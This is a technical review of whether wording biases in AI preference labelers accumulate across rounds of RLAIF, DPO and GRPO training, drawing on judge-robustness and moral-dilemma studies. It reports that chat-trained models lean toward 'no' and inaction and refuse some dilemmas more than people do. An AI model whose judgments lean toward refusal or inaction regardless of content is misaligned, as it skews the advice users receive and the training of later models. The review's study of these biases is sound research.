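# Whether wording biases in AI labelers build up over rounds of AI-feedback training

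## How models are trained on preference labels from other models

Chatbot developers usually finish training a language model with preference learning. The model writes two or more responses to a prompt, a person or another model judges which is better, and training makes responses like the preferred one more likely. When people do the judging, the method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models*, Srivastava and Aggarwal (2025) call RLHF the de facto standard for fitting models to human preferences. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), another language model does some or all of the judging. That model is the labeler, or judge, and the model in training is the policy. Each record that one response beat another is a preference label. A labeler works from a written prompt,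 and its judgments can depend on how the prompt words the question. If they do, the policy learns partly from the wording. If trained models then label data for later models, the bias may grow, hold steady or fade.

A moral dilemma shows how a question's wording can affect a preference label. *OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes a driver who hits a deer on a forest road. The deer is badly injured, and a friend in the car, who knows how to kill it humanely, waits for the driver's decision. Suppose the driver asks a chatbot for advice and it drafts two replies. Response 1 tells the driver to let the friend kill the deer, and Response 2 tells the driver not to. A labeler then reads the story and answers one of two questions: "Do you approve having the friend euthanize the deer?" or "Do you oppose having the friend euthanize the deer?" Both questions follow a template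 from *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026).

The two questions differ only in the verb. A labeler that favours euthanasia should answer yes to "approve" and no to "oppose", and either answer makes Response 1 the winner. But if a labeler is biased towards the word "no" and gives it both times, Response 2 wins under "approve", where "no" counts against euthanasia, and Response 1 wins under "oppose", where it counts in favour. The training label then changes with the verb, even though the scenario and the two responses are the same.

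Each of these questions is a frame, one of several wordings that call for the same verdict. A framing bias is a systematic shift in a labeler's judgments caused by the frame rather than the content. Huang tested ten frontier models on pairs of such questions and found some bias from the form of the question or answer in every configuration.

Labelers in training pipelines more often choose between two responses than answer yes or no, but the question can still be worded in different ways. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024) asked their labeler for the most helpful and honest response in one task and the most harmful response in another. In the second task, training should discourage the response the labeler picks. They could have asked for the less harmful response instead, and a labeler without framing bias would have produced the same preference labels.

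### From the labeler's prompt to the policy

Lee and colleagues, at Google, compared AI labels with human ones on three tasks: summaries of Reddit posts, helpful dialogue and harmless dialogue. Their main labeler was an off-the-shelf model, PaLM 2 Large, and the policy was a much smaller model of the same family, PaLM 2 XS. The labeler's prompt contained, in order, a preamble that set the task, sometimes a few worked examples, the text with its two candidate responses, and an ending such as "Preferred Response=". Some preambles only asked which summary was better, while others ran to several paragraphs and defined coherence, accuracy and coverage. Such written criteria, called a rubric, are an obvious place for a frame to enter.

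After the prompt's ending, the labeler's next token (the unit of text a model generates, here a single digit) should be "1" or "2". The researchers recorded the probability of each and rescaled the two to sum to one. The result is a soft label such as [0.6, 0.4], which assigns a 60% probability to Response 1. With some prompts, the labeler first wrote out its reasoning, which the researchers added to the prompt before recording the probabilities.

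Soft labels preserve small shifts in the labeler's preferences. If one framing yields [0.60, 0.40] and another yields [0.55, 0.45], soft labels pass on the difference, while a pipeline that keeps only the winner records the same label both times. Such hard labels register a framing bias only in close cases, where the shift crosses 0.5 and reverses the label.

The team guarded against a related bias, labelers' tendency to favour a response for its place in the prompt. When the researchers swapped the order of the responses, PaLM 2 Large chose the same position in 18% of pairs and PaLM 2 XS in 56%, so they ran every pair in both orders and averaged the results. They did not average over different preambles, but used for each task only the prompt whose labels had agreed best with human judgments. Any bias caused by that prompt's wording would therefore have affected all of the task's labels.

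The labels then train a reward model, a network that takes a prompt and one response and returns a number. The usual formula converts two such numbers into the probability that Response 1 wins:

$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_1 - r_2)}}$$

Training adjusts the rewards $r_1$ and $r_2$ until these probabilities match the labels as well as they can. For a label of [0.6, 0.4], the probabilities match when $r_1 - r_2$ is ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. For [0.4, 0.6], the difference is about −0.41. The reward model receives only the responses and the labels, not the labeler's prompt, so it cannot separate the labeler's judgment about the deer from the effect of the verb.

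In the reinforcement learning stage the policy writes responses, the reward model scores them, and each update makes high-scoring responses more likely. A policy that chases reward without limit tends to end up with odd text that scores well and reads badly. Developers therefore penalise departures from a reference policy, usually the model as it stood before this stage. The policy maximises

$$\mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

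where $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the response, KL a measure of how far the policy's probabilities $\pi$ have moved from the reference policy's, and $\beta$ the strength of the penalty. This problem has a known exact solution, on which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, built their method:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

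A reward gap of $\Delta$ between two responses thus multiplies the odds between them by $e^{\Delta/\beta}$. With $\beta = 0.1$, a gap of 0.1 caused entirely by the frame would multiply the odds by about 2.7. Real training only approximates this optimum, but a given bias in the rewards still moves the policy more when the penalty is weaker. Rafailov and colleagues also prove that adding the same amount to the reward of every response to a prompt leaves the optimal policy unchanged. A frame therefore biases the optimal policy only if it makes the labeler favour one response over another, rather than raising every reward equally.

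Lee and colleagues also tried a direct variant without a reward model. The labeler rates each new response from 1 to 10 during training. The reward is the average of the ten possible scores, weighted by the labeler's probability for each and rescaled to lie between −1 and 1. They dropped the reward model to avoid staleness, in which a reward model trained on the initial policy's outputs becomes less reliable as the policy moves away from them. In the direct variant, the wording of the scoring prompt can affect every update.

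AI labels are popular because they are cheap and seem to work. Lee and colleagues estimated that an AI label cost about $0.06 and a human label $0.67, at 2023 prices. Human evaluators preferred the RLAIF policy to a baseline without preference training 71% of the time for summaries and 63% for helpful dialogue. The RLHF figures were 73% and 64%, not significantly different from RLAIF's. On the harmless dialogue task, evaluators rated 88% of RLAIF responses harmless, against 76% for RLHF and 64% for the baseline. The direct variant of RLAIF beat the baseline 74% of the time on summaries and 66% on helpful dialogue. Part of the gain on summaries came from longer outputs. Correcting for length lowered RLAIF's win rate from 71% to 59% and RLHF's from 73% to 61%.

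These measure average quality, and a policy could score well on them while leaning to one side on contested questions. Equal scores also don't make AI and human labels interchangeable. Dolan (2025), in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*, reported psychology experiments on moral dilemmas in which language models leaned towards answering "no" whatever the question's polarity, while human participants did not.

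### DPO and GRPO

Many developers now use other training methods on the same kind of data. Direct preference optimization (DPO), the method of Rafailov and colleagues, needs no separate reward model. They solved the equation for the optimal policy backwards, so that the reward becomes $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ plus a term that cancels when two responses share a prompt. The policy can then learn from the preference labels themselves, by minimising

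$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

where $y_w$ is the winning response, $y_l$ the losing one and $\sigma$ the logistic function used above for the reward model. Each update raises the probability of the winner relative to the loser, with the most weight on pairs that the policy currently ranks against the label. A label that a frame has flipped therefore gains weight as the rest of the data teach the policy the opposite.

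The Chinese laboratory DeepSeek introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO) in *DeepSeekMath* (2024) and used it again for the model in its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). The model being trained writes a group of responses to one prompt, 64 of them in *DeepSeekMath*, and a reward model scores each. GRPO subtracts the group's mean score from each response's score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Training then makes responses above the mean more likely and those below it less likely. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), GRPO often uses far more samples per prompt than older methods because it values each response only relative to the others in its group. Wording that raises every score in the group by the same amount has no effect, but the division can enlarge a bias that favours some responses. Scores of 7.0,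 7.0, 7.1 and 7.1 become −1, −1, +1 and +1, as do scores of 2, 2, 7 and 7. If the responses would score nearly the same on content, a difference of 0.1 due to wording can therefore determine which ones training rewards.

### What carries over from one round to the next

A round is one cycle of generating responses, labeling them and training on the labels. Developers can run several rounds, and what carries over from one to the next depends on the set-up.

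In the simplest loop the labeler is a fixed outside model. Lee and colleagues mention an iterative form of RLAIF in which developers periodically train a new reward model on the latest policy's outputs. If the labeler and its prompt stay the same, so does its bias, and only the policy carries anything forward. The reference policy then matters a great deal. If it remains the original model, the penalty reflects the whole distance the policy has travelled. The iterative procedure in *DeepSeekMath* resets the reference policy to the current policy at the start of each round, and the penalty covers only the newest stretch. (The rewards there trace back to checks of mathematical answers, so the example concerns the machinery and not moral judgment.)

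A policy can also label its own outputs. In the helpful-dialogue test of the direct variant, Lee and colleagues used the same saved model as the labeler and the starting policy, but kept the labeler frozen while the policy changed. If developers instead update the labeler along with the policy, the same weights produce and label the outputs, and a bias the model learned from earlier labels can reappear in the labels it gives next.

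A finished policy can also become the labeler for its successor. If the successor starts from quite different weights, the old model influences it only through judgments about particular responses. The successor then picks up a wording bias only if those judgments reflect the bias and training on them teaches it.

Developers can train a later policy on text from an earlier one. Any bias that shaped the text then enters the later policy's training data, even if the developers have since replaced the labeler. *DeepSeekMath* describes a similar practice on a smaller scale, in which the reward model is trained each round on the new policy's outputs together with 10% of data from earlier rounds. A developer can combine several of these loops in one training run.

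### Three links between a wording and a growing bias

A framing bias can build up across generations only if the wording shifts the labels, the shifted labels shift the policy trained on them, and the policy passes the shift to the next labeler. No known study follows a moral framing bias through all three steps, so the evidence has to come from experiments on one or two of them, often with other kinds of bias.

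Lee and colleagues trained two summarization policies that differed only in the labeler's prompt. One prompt asked which summary was better; the other added detailed criteria and a request for reasoning. The labels agreed with human preferences 76.1% of the time with the first prompt and 78.0% with the second, but evaluators preferred summaries from the policy trained with the detailed prompt 59% of the time. So small changes in labels can affect the policy. However, this is a single comparison, the prompts differed in much more than wording, and the outcome measured was general quality rather than bias in a particular direction. Lee and colleagues also warn that labelers may transfer their biases to preference labels and that the trained policies may amplify them, but they do not measure either effect.

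A bias is least certain to carry over when a trained policy becomes the next labeler. Writing advice and judging advice are different tasks, so a model that has learned to advise against killing the deer will not necessarily prefer such advice when it compares two replies. It also may not inherit the original sensitivity to wording. If every label came from the "approve" question, the policy could not have learned from those labels that "approve" and "oppose" lead to different verdicts. But it could have learned to favour one kind of answer, and as a labeler it might then favour that answer under both questions. A test that looked only for disagreement between frames would miss this bias, so researchers need to track the average lean as well as the gap between frames.

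Suppose a labeler picks the reply in favour of euthanasia in 60% of test cases under one frame and 50% under the other, a gap of 10 percentage points. If the next generation of labeler judges the same cases and the gap is still about 10 points, the bias persists. If the gap has shrunk to 5 points, the bias decays, and if it has widened to 15, the bias compounds. The same terms apply to bias in what a policy writes, but the two measurements can give different results. With a fixed outside labeler, the gap in the labels does not change, while the policy may become more biased each round because every round pushes it in the same direction.

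## How much wording shifts the judgments of labeling models

Researchers have tested the first link, from wording to judgment, far more often than the other two. Most of these studies ask a model the same moral question in several wordings and count how often its verdict changes. Fewer test models as labelers, and only some of those use the comparisons and scores that training pipelines rely on.

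### Moral dilemmas

The psychology experiments that Dolan reported come from *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025). In the first, GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5, Llama 3.1 and 285 people from a representative US sample answered 22 dilemmas. Thirteen were moral, such as whether to allow medically assisted suicide, and nine set self-interest against the common good, such as whether to save water in a drought. The models endorsed inaction more often than people did on the moral dilemmas. In the second experiment, with 474 people, the researchers reworded dilemmas into logically equivalent versions and found that most of the models leaned towards "no". A third experiment, with 491 people, found the same lean on everyday problems adapted from the Reddit forum "Am I the Asshole?".

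On the everyday problems, people's answers shifted by an average of 4.6 percentage points between the two wordings, according to 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No*. The four models' average shifts ranged from 9.8 to 33.7 points, about two to seven times as large.

The models' preference for doing nothing is separate from their sensitivity to wording, because a model can favour inaction however the question is worded. A labeler with that preference would push a policy towards cautious advice under every frame. The preference would show up in the labeler's average judgment across frames, even if the gap between frames were zero.

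*Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance* (Elkins and Chun, 2026) asked 16 models to agree or disagree with statements about 14 dilemmas, for example that a hospital should, or should not, override a patient's refusal of treatment. Disagreeing with "should not" counted as support for the action. Four small models, with 1 to 4 billion parameters, supported the action 24% of the time under "should" and 77% under "should not". This was because they disagreed almost equally often with both versions, 76% of the time for "should" and 77% for "should not". Most commercial models were steadier, though agreement among the 16 models fell from 73% to 59% when the statement was negated.

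Elkins and Chun checked a sample of 198 responses by hand and found only one that treated the action as permissible but not required, a position that would allow someone to reject both statements without contradiction. They also found that the forced choice between agreeing and disagreeing exaggerated support for the actions by 38%, because many responses hedged or abstained. When they tried using a language model to code the responses, it sorted the hedged ones into agreement and disagreement. A labeler that does this in training would turn an undecided answer into a firm preference.

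Models also change their judgments when a prompt's format changes but its meaning stays the same. *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* (Oh and Demberg, 2025) tested four open models on 50,000 scenarios in which a self-driving car with failed brakes must endanger one group or another. Each scenario appeared in 16 formats. Some formats renamed "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)", some reversed the order of the options, and others changed only the marks that separate the instructions from the scenario. The most consistent model, Llama 3.1 70B, changed its answer in 16% of scenarios on average when the options kept their "Case" names and in 25% when they had letters. It gave the same answer in all 16 formats in only 12.6% of scenarios.

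That last figure looks worse than it is because each scenario had 15 chances to change. If every new format had changed a random 21% of answers, roughly the model's average, only about 3% of scenarios would have stayed the same throughout. More than that did, so the changes must have clustered in certain scenarios. Further tests, with scenarios that differed in only one respect, indicate which ones. The model's verdict changed in 16% of choices between people and pets and 22% of choices between more and fewer lives, but in 70% of choices between men and women. Some of these changes were probably random, since Oh and Demberg sampled the answers at a temperature (a setting for randomness) of 0.6.

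Huang found the same pattern in frontier models and fitted a formula to it:

$$p_{\pm} = \sigma\!\left(\frac{\theta \pm m}{s}\right)$$

Here $p$ is the probability that the model endorses an action, and $\theta$ is its underlying stance, from −1 to 1, which Huang estimated from ratings. The strength of the frame's effect is $m$, which takes a plus sign when the frame favours the action and a minus sign when it counts against it. The parameter $s$ is small for a model that turns slight preferences into firm verdicts. Suppose $m$ and $s$ are both 0.2. If the model is evenly divided about killing the deer ($\theta = 0$), it endorses the killing 73% of the time when the frame favours it and 27% when the frame counts against it. If the model strongly favours the killing ($\theta = 0.8$), the figures are 99% and 95%.

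A labeler can thus appear robust only because the test questions are easy for it. One of Huang's models, Gemini 3 Flash, had an average bias near zero, but it was close to undecided on only three of the dilemmas, and the fit suggested two large pulls in opposite directions. The formula also implies that a bias measured on one set of questions does not apply to another. A developer would have to measure framing bias on the pairs that the labeler will judge, especially those on which it is nearly undecided.

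### Labelers given positive and negated questions

In *When Wording Steers the Evaluation*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models on four tasks that developers give to labelers. The models judged whether answers were true, whether responses gave real help with a forbidden goal (a successful "jailbreak"), whether texts were toxic and whether sentences were grammatical. The jailbreak task had 300 items, and the other three had 1,000 each. Every item came with a positive question, such as "Is this response toxic?", and a negated one, such as "Is this response non-toxic?".

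If a comment is insulting, a labeler that answers "yes" to the first question and "no" to the second is consistent. One that answers "no" and then "yes" is wrong about the comment but still consistent. Answering "yes" to both or "no" to both is a contradiction, and the inconsistency rate is the percentage of items with a contradiction. The second measure, acquiescence bias, is based on the share of "yes" answers across both questions. A consistent labeler gives one "yes" per item, so only contradictions can move this share away from 50%.

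Suppose a labeler is asked both whether each of 100 comments is toxic and whether it is non-toxic, and contradicts itself on six. If it says "no" twice on five of them and "yes" twice on one, its inconsistency is 6% and it has answered "yes" 96 times out of 200, or 48%. This labeler leans toward "no", so it will tend to let toxic comments through when asked only whether comments are toxic, and to reject harmless ones when asked only whether they are non-toxic. If the contradictions instead split three and three, inconsistency is still 6%, but the share of yeses is exactly 50% and the labeler favours neither answer.

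The team averaged the share of yeses over the four tasks, weighted by their size, and centred the result so that a positive score means a lean towards "yes". These are some of the results from Hwang and colleagues:

| Labeler | Inconsistency (%) | Acquiescence bias (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 66.3 | +0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 23.7 | +2.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.9 | +2.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 59.5 | −18.2 |
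| Qwen 2.5 14B | 26.4 | −3.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 7.0 | +2.2 |
| GPT-4o | 7.6 | −0.6 |
| GPT-5-mini | 5.7 | −0.8 |
| GPT-5 | 5.8 | −1.4 |

All four Llama models leaned towards "yes", all four OpenAI models leaned towards "no", and the Qwen models were split. Among the larger models, the lean was never more than about two and a half points. The smallest Llama contradicted itself on two thirds of items but had almost no overall lean, because it answered "yes" to both wordings nearly as often as it answered "no" to both. The lean matters more than the inconsistency for whether bias builds up over training rounds, since errors in both directions give a policy no consistent direction to learn.

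A model's overall lean towards "yes" or "no" can hide larger leans on individual tasks. Hwang and colleagues found that models leaned towards "yes" on toxicity and grammar questions and towards "no" on jailbreak and truthfulness questions. GPT-5 contradicted itself on 2.1% of toxicity items but 10.7% of jailbreak items. These inconsistency rates include any contradictions a labeler would produce if asked the same question twice in the same words, so they are upper limits on the effect of wording.

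### Comparisons and scores

Yes–no studies are an imperfect guide to comparisons and scores, because a labeler that leans towards "no" has no obvious reason to prefer Response 1 to Response 2. In *JudgeSense*, a study closer to what happens in training, Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) tested 25 labelers from six providers on 880 items in four tasks. The labelers decided whether a statement was correct, rated the coherence of a summary from 1 to 5, chose the passage that better answered a query and chose the better of two chatbot responses. Each item came with two equivalent instructions, such as "Is this statement factually correct?" and "Is the following statement accurate?".

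The team ran each instruction twice, which let them separate the effect of wording from random variation. For example, if a labeler gives the same judgment on 97% of exact repeats and 92% of reworded ones, rewording has lowered agreement by 5 points. Rewording lowered agreement on all four tasks, and on two of them the drop exceeded the threshold the team had set in advance for a practically meaningful effect. Agreement fell most on the 1-to-5 ratings, by about three times as much as on the next most affected task. These ratings remained the least stable even when the team collapsed the scale to two values.

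Such tests are easy to get wrong. Bellibatlu and colleagues withdrew an earlier version of their benchmark, in part because one template reversed the meaning of the answers and so inflated disagreement for every labeler. The new version contains no reversed questions, which makes its estimates cleaner but limits them to mild rewording. It therefore doesn't test whether asking for the more harmful response gives the same labels as asking for the less harmful one.

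For comparisons alone, *The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) found a larger effect in a much smaller test. Two OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, compared pairs of responses to ten questions, 20 times with each of two equivalent prompts. The majority winner changed with the prompt in 5 of the 20 cases (25%). Yagubyan deliberately chose pairs of similar quality, with average scores of 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10. Judgments of such pairs also vary when the prompt stays the same. In the main experiment, which used 29 questions and an unchanged prompt, an average of 13.6% of votes went against the majority, and on one question 56% did. With 20 votes per prompt, chance alone could have reversed some majorities, so 25% probably overestimates the effect of wording.

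Still, close pairs are common in training, where both responses often come from the same policy. An average over easy and hard pairs may therefore understate how often wording determines which response the labeler prefers.

Wording can change a labeler's confidence even when its choice stays the same. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026) describes tests of Jev, an AI decision model that returns a probability with each choice. Jev chose between a certain outcome and a gamble with the same expected value, described either as gains or as losses. It took the certain option in all 500 trials with gain wording and in 485 of 500 with loss wording, but the loss wording raised the probability it assigned to the gamble by 34 percentage points on average. Hard labels, which record only the choice, would have shown almost no framing bias here. Soft labels, which record the probabilities and were used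 in Lee and colleagues' RLAIF experiments, would have shown a large bias. In an edited version of the task, Jev always chose the certain option, and the loss wording lowered the probability it assigned to the gamble by 11 points. Because the direction of the bias depends on the scenario, a fixed correction would not remove it.

Huang's results are more encouraging about scores. The models also rated each course of action on numerical scales, under 24 combinations of scale, wording and direction. Estimates of a model's stance, on a scale from −1 to 1, typically varied by 0.10 to 0.21 between equivalent forms, while the largest bias on yes–no questions was 0.91. Ratings were the least stable format in *JudgeSense*, but the two studies measured different things. Bellibatlu and colleagues counted every change of rating as a disagreement, even from 3 to 4, while Huang measured how far the estimates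 moved, so scores may well change often but by small amounts. The content also differed, with summaries in *JudgeSense* and moral dilemmas in Huang's study.

Small changes in scores matter only if they differ between the two responses being compared, since an equal shift in both cancels out. Agreement rates cannot show whether the shifts differ, because they record only whether each rating changed. A more useful test would score both responses to a prompt under each frame and report how much the gap between their scores changes. Parts of a labeler's prompt other than the question can also bias the labels, including a skewed set of worked examples.

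### Larger models and reasoning models

Much of the evidence for large wording effects comes from small or old models. In the tests by Hwang and colleagues, inconsistency fell from 66% for the 1-billion-parameter Llama to 8% for the 70-billion-parameter versions. But Qwen 2.5 14B was less consistent than the 7B version, mainly because it gave inconsistent answers on 71% of toxicity items. Bellibatlu and colleagues found that the number of parameters did not predict stability within a single model family. Greater size seems to prevent near-random answers, but to help less reliably after that.

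Reasoning before answering may help more. In *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (late 2026), Chandramouli and Gernand offered models a choice between saving a third of 600 people or other units for certain and gambling on saving all or none. Describing the certain option as a loss of 400 lowered the share of answers choosing it by 27 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 79 for Llama 4 Maverick, and amounts in between for the other four models. But the researchers had asked all six models to answer directly and had switched off Gemini's reasoning. They cite *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026), a comparison of 20 models in which gain and loss wording affected conversational models but not reasoning models.

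Both results can be right, but they concern attitudes to risk and outright choices, and outright choices can hide weaker effects of wording. In *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (2026), seven models gave advice on high-stakes decisions that presented the same probability as a gain or a loss. The recommendation changed in 32% of 6,644 cases, and 98% of the changes were to or from "uncertain". The models seldom reversed their advice, but a labeler that must name a winner cannot answer "uncertain".

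Reasoning reduces framing bias on moral questions but doesn't eliminate it. Elkins and Chun found that the reasoning version of Grok 4.1 was 57% less sensitive to negation than the version without reasoning. Himmelreich (2026), in *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, tried four wordings of the trolley problem, in which pulling a lever diverts a runaway trolley so that it kills fewer people. The reasoning models o3 and o3-mini endorsed pulling the lever at least 86% of the time in every wording. But in the footbridge version, where the only way to save the group is to push someone in front of the trolley, o3-mini endorsed pushing 2% of the time when the prompt only named the dilemma and 71% of the time when the prompt described it. Much of that difference came from refusals, which fell from 86% to none.

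Huang's study covers the newest models in this literature, including Claude Opus 5, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6-Luna, and separates three possible causes of the yes–no bias. A model that keeps answering "no" might favor the word itself, the position where it is printed, or rejection. Huang varied these separately, partly by replacing "yes" and "no" with neutral labels such as A and B. Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning had the largest overall bias, −0.91 on a scale from −1 to 1, with the word accounting for −0.70 and its position for −0.21. With reasoning switched on, the overall bias shrank by 0.70.

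GPT-5.6-Luna would have passed the usual test, since with reasoning effort set to none, its answers to "approve" and "oppose" differed by only −0.08, which is within the margin of error. But with neutral labels, it leaned by 0.42 towards whichever answer was affirmative. Maximum reasoning effort roughly halved this lean, to 0.22, and the usual test still showed almost no effect. Sonnet 5 had a similar lean of about 0.3 that the usual test missed. Opus 5 at maximum reasoning did best, with small values on every component, though Huang could not tell whether it resisted framing or simply held firm views on these dilemmas.

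Requesting reasoning also does not guarantee that a model will reason. At the low-effort setting, Sonnet 4.6 produced no reasoning on 96.5% of calls, and Sonnet 5 produced none on 99.1%. A developer who labels a large dataset on a low setting to save money may therefore get almost no reasoning from the model. The prompts in the study by Hwang and colleagues asked for step-by-step reasoning, and some labelers used it to justify contradictory verdicts.

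### Changes of wording that change the question

Some of the most striking effects in this literature are not clearly framing biases. In Himmelreich's trolley experiment, GPT-4o endorsed pulling the lever 14% of the time when asked "Should I pull the lever?" and 99% when asked whether pulling it was morally permissible. These answers don't contradict each other, because something can be permissible without being what a person should do. GPT-4o also rarely answered "no" to the first question. It refused or gave no clear answer 69% of the time, and a labeler that did the same would leave cases unlabeled rather than reverse their labels. Himmelreich also sent the "should" question to the same version of the model nine days apart, and the endorsement rate was 30% the first time and 14% the second. Researchers who test two wordings on different days could mistake such drift for an effect of wording.

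Other studies change the story on purpose. Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, gave 22 models dilemmas in which an action breaks a moral rule, such as killing a gang leader to save hostages. They then added either an explicit statement of the benefits, a vivid description of the suffering, or a personal tie, so that the hostages became the reader's family. Nearly all the models became more willing to break the rule, mostly by 5 to 15 percentage points. A survey of 132 people found shifts of a similar size, but personal ties moved people most, by 12 points, and explicit benefits least, by 8, whereas most models responded most strongly to explicit benefits.

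Many people believe they owe more to their own family than to strangers. For them the personal tie is a relevant fact, and a labeler that ignored it would make a mistake. The vivid description is a harder case, because it adds emotion but leaves the outcome much the same. None of the three additions is a frame in the sense used here. Sauter and Schirmer treated ordinary wording effects as a nuisance, and to remove them averaged over three forms of the question and both orders of the options.

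In *Framing Matters*, Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2026) rewrote stories about two-option decisions, trying to change the presentation but not the facts, and compared the effect with that of plain paraphrases. On moral dilemmas, three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters changed their decision in 33% to 43% of cases when the new version stressed values that favoured the other option, compared with 12% to 14% for the paraphrases. More vivid language had about the same effect as paraphrase. Stressing short-term or long-term consequences had a clearly larger effect than paraphrase in only one of the three models. Even the strongest effect is open to dispute, because one of the examples changes "a post with harmful ideology" to "a contested idea raising an open debate", which a reader could reasonably take to describe a less harmful post.

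In a training pipeline, the developer writes the labeler's question and may use the same wording for every pair, so that wording can push thousands of labels in one direction. Users write the dilemmas, so their wording varies from prompt to prompt. It can bias individual labels, but those biases add up to a common direction only if users, or the responses, tend to stress the same things.

### Chat training as a source of the bias

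In their last experiment, Cheung and colleagues compared three versions of Llama 3.1 to find the source of the bias toward "no". Only the version trained as a chatbot had the bias. It was absent from the version trained only to predict text and from Centaur, a version trained further on data from psychology experiments. Further training alone is therefore not enough to cause the bias, and something in the chatbot training seems responsible. But that training combines several steps, and comparing finished models cannot show whether preference learning is the cause. The experiment also covered only one model family.

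Earlier work had suggested the same for other biases. *Instructed to Bias* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2024) compared GPT-3, Mistral and T5 with versions trained to follow instructions, some of them also with human feedback, and found stronger biases in the trained versions. One test offered a phone for $130 with a quality rating of 40 and another for $350 with a rating of 60, then added a third for $438, also rated 60. Nobody has reason to buy the third phone, but its presence makes people more likely to choose the second. Itzhak and colleagues measured how much such irrelevant changes shifted each model's choices. They read the original models' choices from the probabilities of predefined answers and the trained models' choices from generated text, so part of the difference may come from the method.

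Maximilian Maier, who co-wrote the study of moral dilemmas, told Dolan that the biases arose from fitting models to what the company and its users considered good chatbot behavior. If the chatbot's raters were like the study's participants, training produced a bias that the raters did not have. Experiments that test whether a policy learns framing bias from its labeler therefore need a comparison policy trained the same way on labels without that bias. Otherwise, a bias caused by chat training itself could be mistaken for one learned from the labeler.

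## What theory predicts when a biased labeler is used repeatedly

A labeler whose verdicts change with the wording does not always bias the policy that learns from it, because some effects of wording cancel out before training starts. Some of the effects that reach the policy never grow, and simple algebra shows which ones do. Two bodies of theory also cover long runs, one on chains of learners and a newer one on models that reward themselves.

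### Which part of a score can train the policy

Suppose a labeler scores response $y$ to prompt $x$ under frame $f$. The score splits into three parts:

$$s_f(x,y) = q(x,y) + a_f(x) + d_f(x,y)$$

Here $q$ is the quality of the response, $a_f$ is a shift that the frame gives equally to every response to the prompt, and $d_f$ is a shift that favours some responses over others. To make the split unique, let $d_f$ average zero across the responses to each prompt, so that $a_f$ includes any shift common to all of them.

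Take the two replies about the injured deer and suppose that both deserve a 7. Under one frame the labeler scores them 7.95 and 8.05. Then $a_f$ is 1, while $d_f$ is −0.05 for the first reply and +0.05 for the second. The wording has moved both scores by about a point, but only the gap of 0.1 between them matters for training, because a comparison depends on the difference:

$$s_f(x,y_1)-s_f(x,y_2) = \big[q(x,y_1)-q(x,y_2)\big] + \big[d_f(x,y_1)-d_f(x,y_2)\big]$$

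The common shift $a_f$ cancels. It also cancels in GRPO's group scores, because subtracting the group's mean removes it from each individual score and the standard deviation does not depend on it.

Rafailov and colleagues show that adding the same amount $a_f$ to every reward doesn't change the optimal policy under a penalty of strength $\beta$. The addition multiplies the weight of every response by $e^{a_f/\beta}$, and that factor cancels when the weights are rescaled to sum to one.

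The cancellation fails if the labeler scores one response under frame $f$ and the other under frame $g$, because the difference between the scores then contains $a_f - a_g$, which could be a whole point. It also fails if the developer keeps only responses that score above a fixed threshold, since the wording then affects which prompts supply training data. A bounded scale can also hide differences in quality. If two responses deserve 9.2 and 9.8 out of 10, a frame that adds a point puts both at 10.

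The part that favours some responses, $d_f$, can include a bias present under every frame. Suppose a labeler favours advice to do nothing by 0.3 under "approve" and by 0.1 under "oppose". The average bias is 0.2, to which the "approve" frame adds 0.1 and from which the "oppose" frame subtracts 0.1. A developer who always asks the "approve" question trains the policy on the full 0.3.

### How far one round moves the policy, and how far five do

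Taking logarithms of the formula for the optimal policy, $\pi^* \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{s/\beta}$, gives the log-odds between two responses:

$$\log\frac{\pi^*(y_1\mid x)}{\pi^*(y_2\mid x)} = \log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2\mid x)} + \frac{s_f(x,y_1)-s_f(x,y_2)}{\beta}$$

If the two responses are equally good, their scores differ only by the difference in $d_f$, written $\Delta$. One round therefore shifts the log-odds between them by $\Delta/\beta$.

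The numbers in this example are invented, and no study has measured them for a framing bias. If $\Delta$ is 0.1, $\beta$ is 0.5, and the original policy chooses each response half the time, one round shifts the log-odds by 0.2 and raises the probability of the favoured response from 50% to 55%.

What a second round does depends on the reference policy. If the developer resets the reference to the latest policy, the new shift starts from 55% and the log-odds reach 0.4. After $T$ rounds they reach $T\Delta/\beta$. If every round restarts from the original model with the same labeler, each round has the same optimum as the first:

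| Rounds | Favoured response, reference reset each round | Favoured response, restart from the original model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 55% |
| 2 | 60% | 55% |
| 5 | 73% | 55% |
| 10 | 88% | 55% |
| 20 | 98% | 55% |

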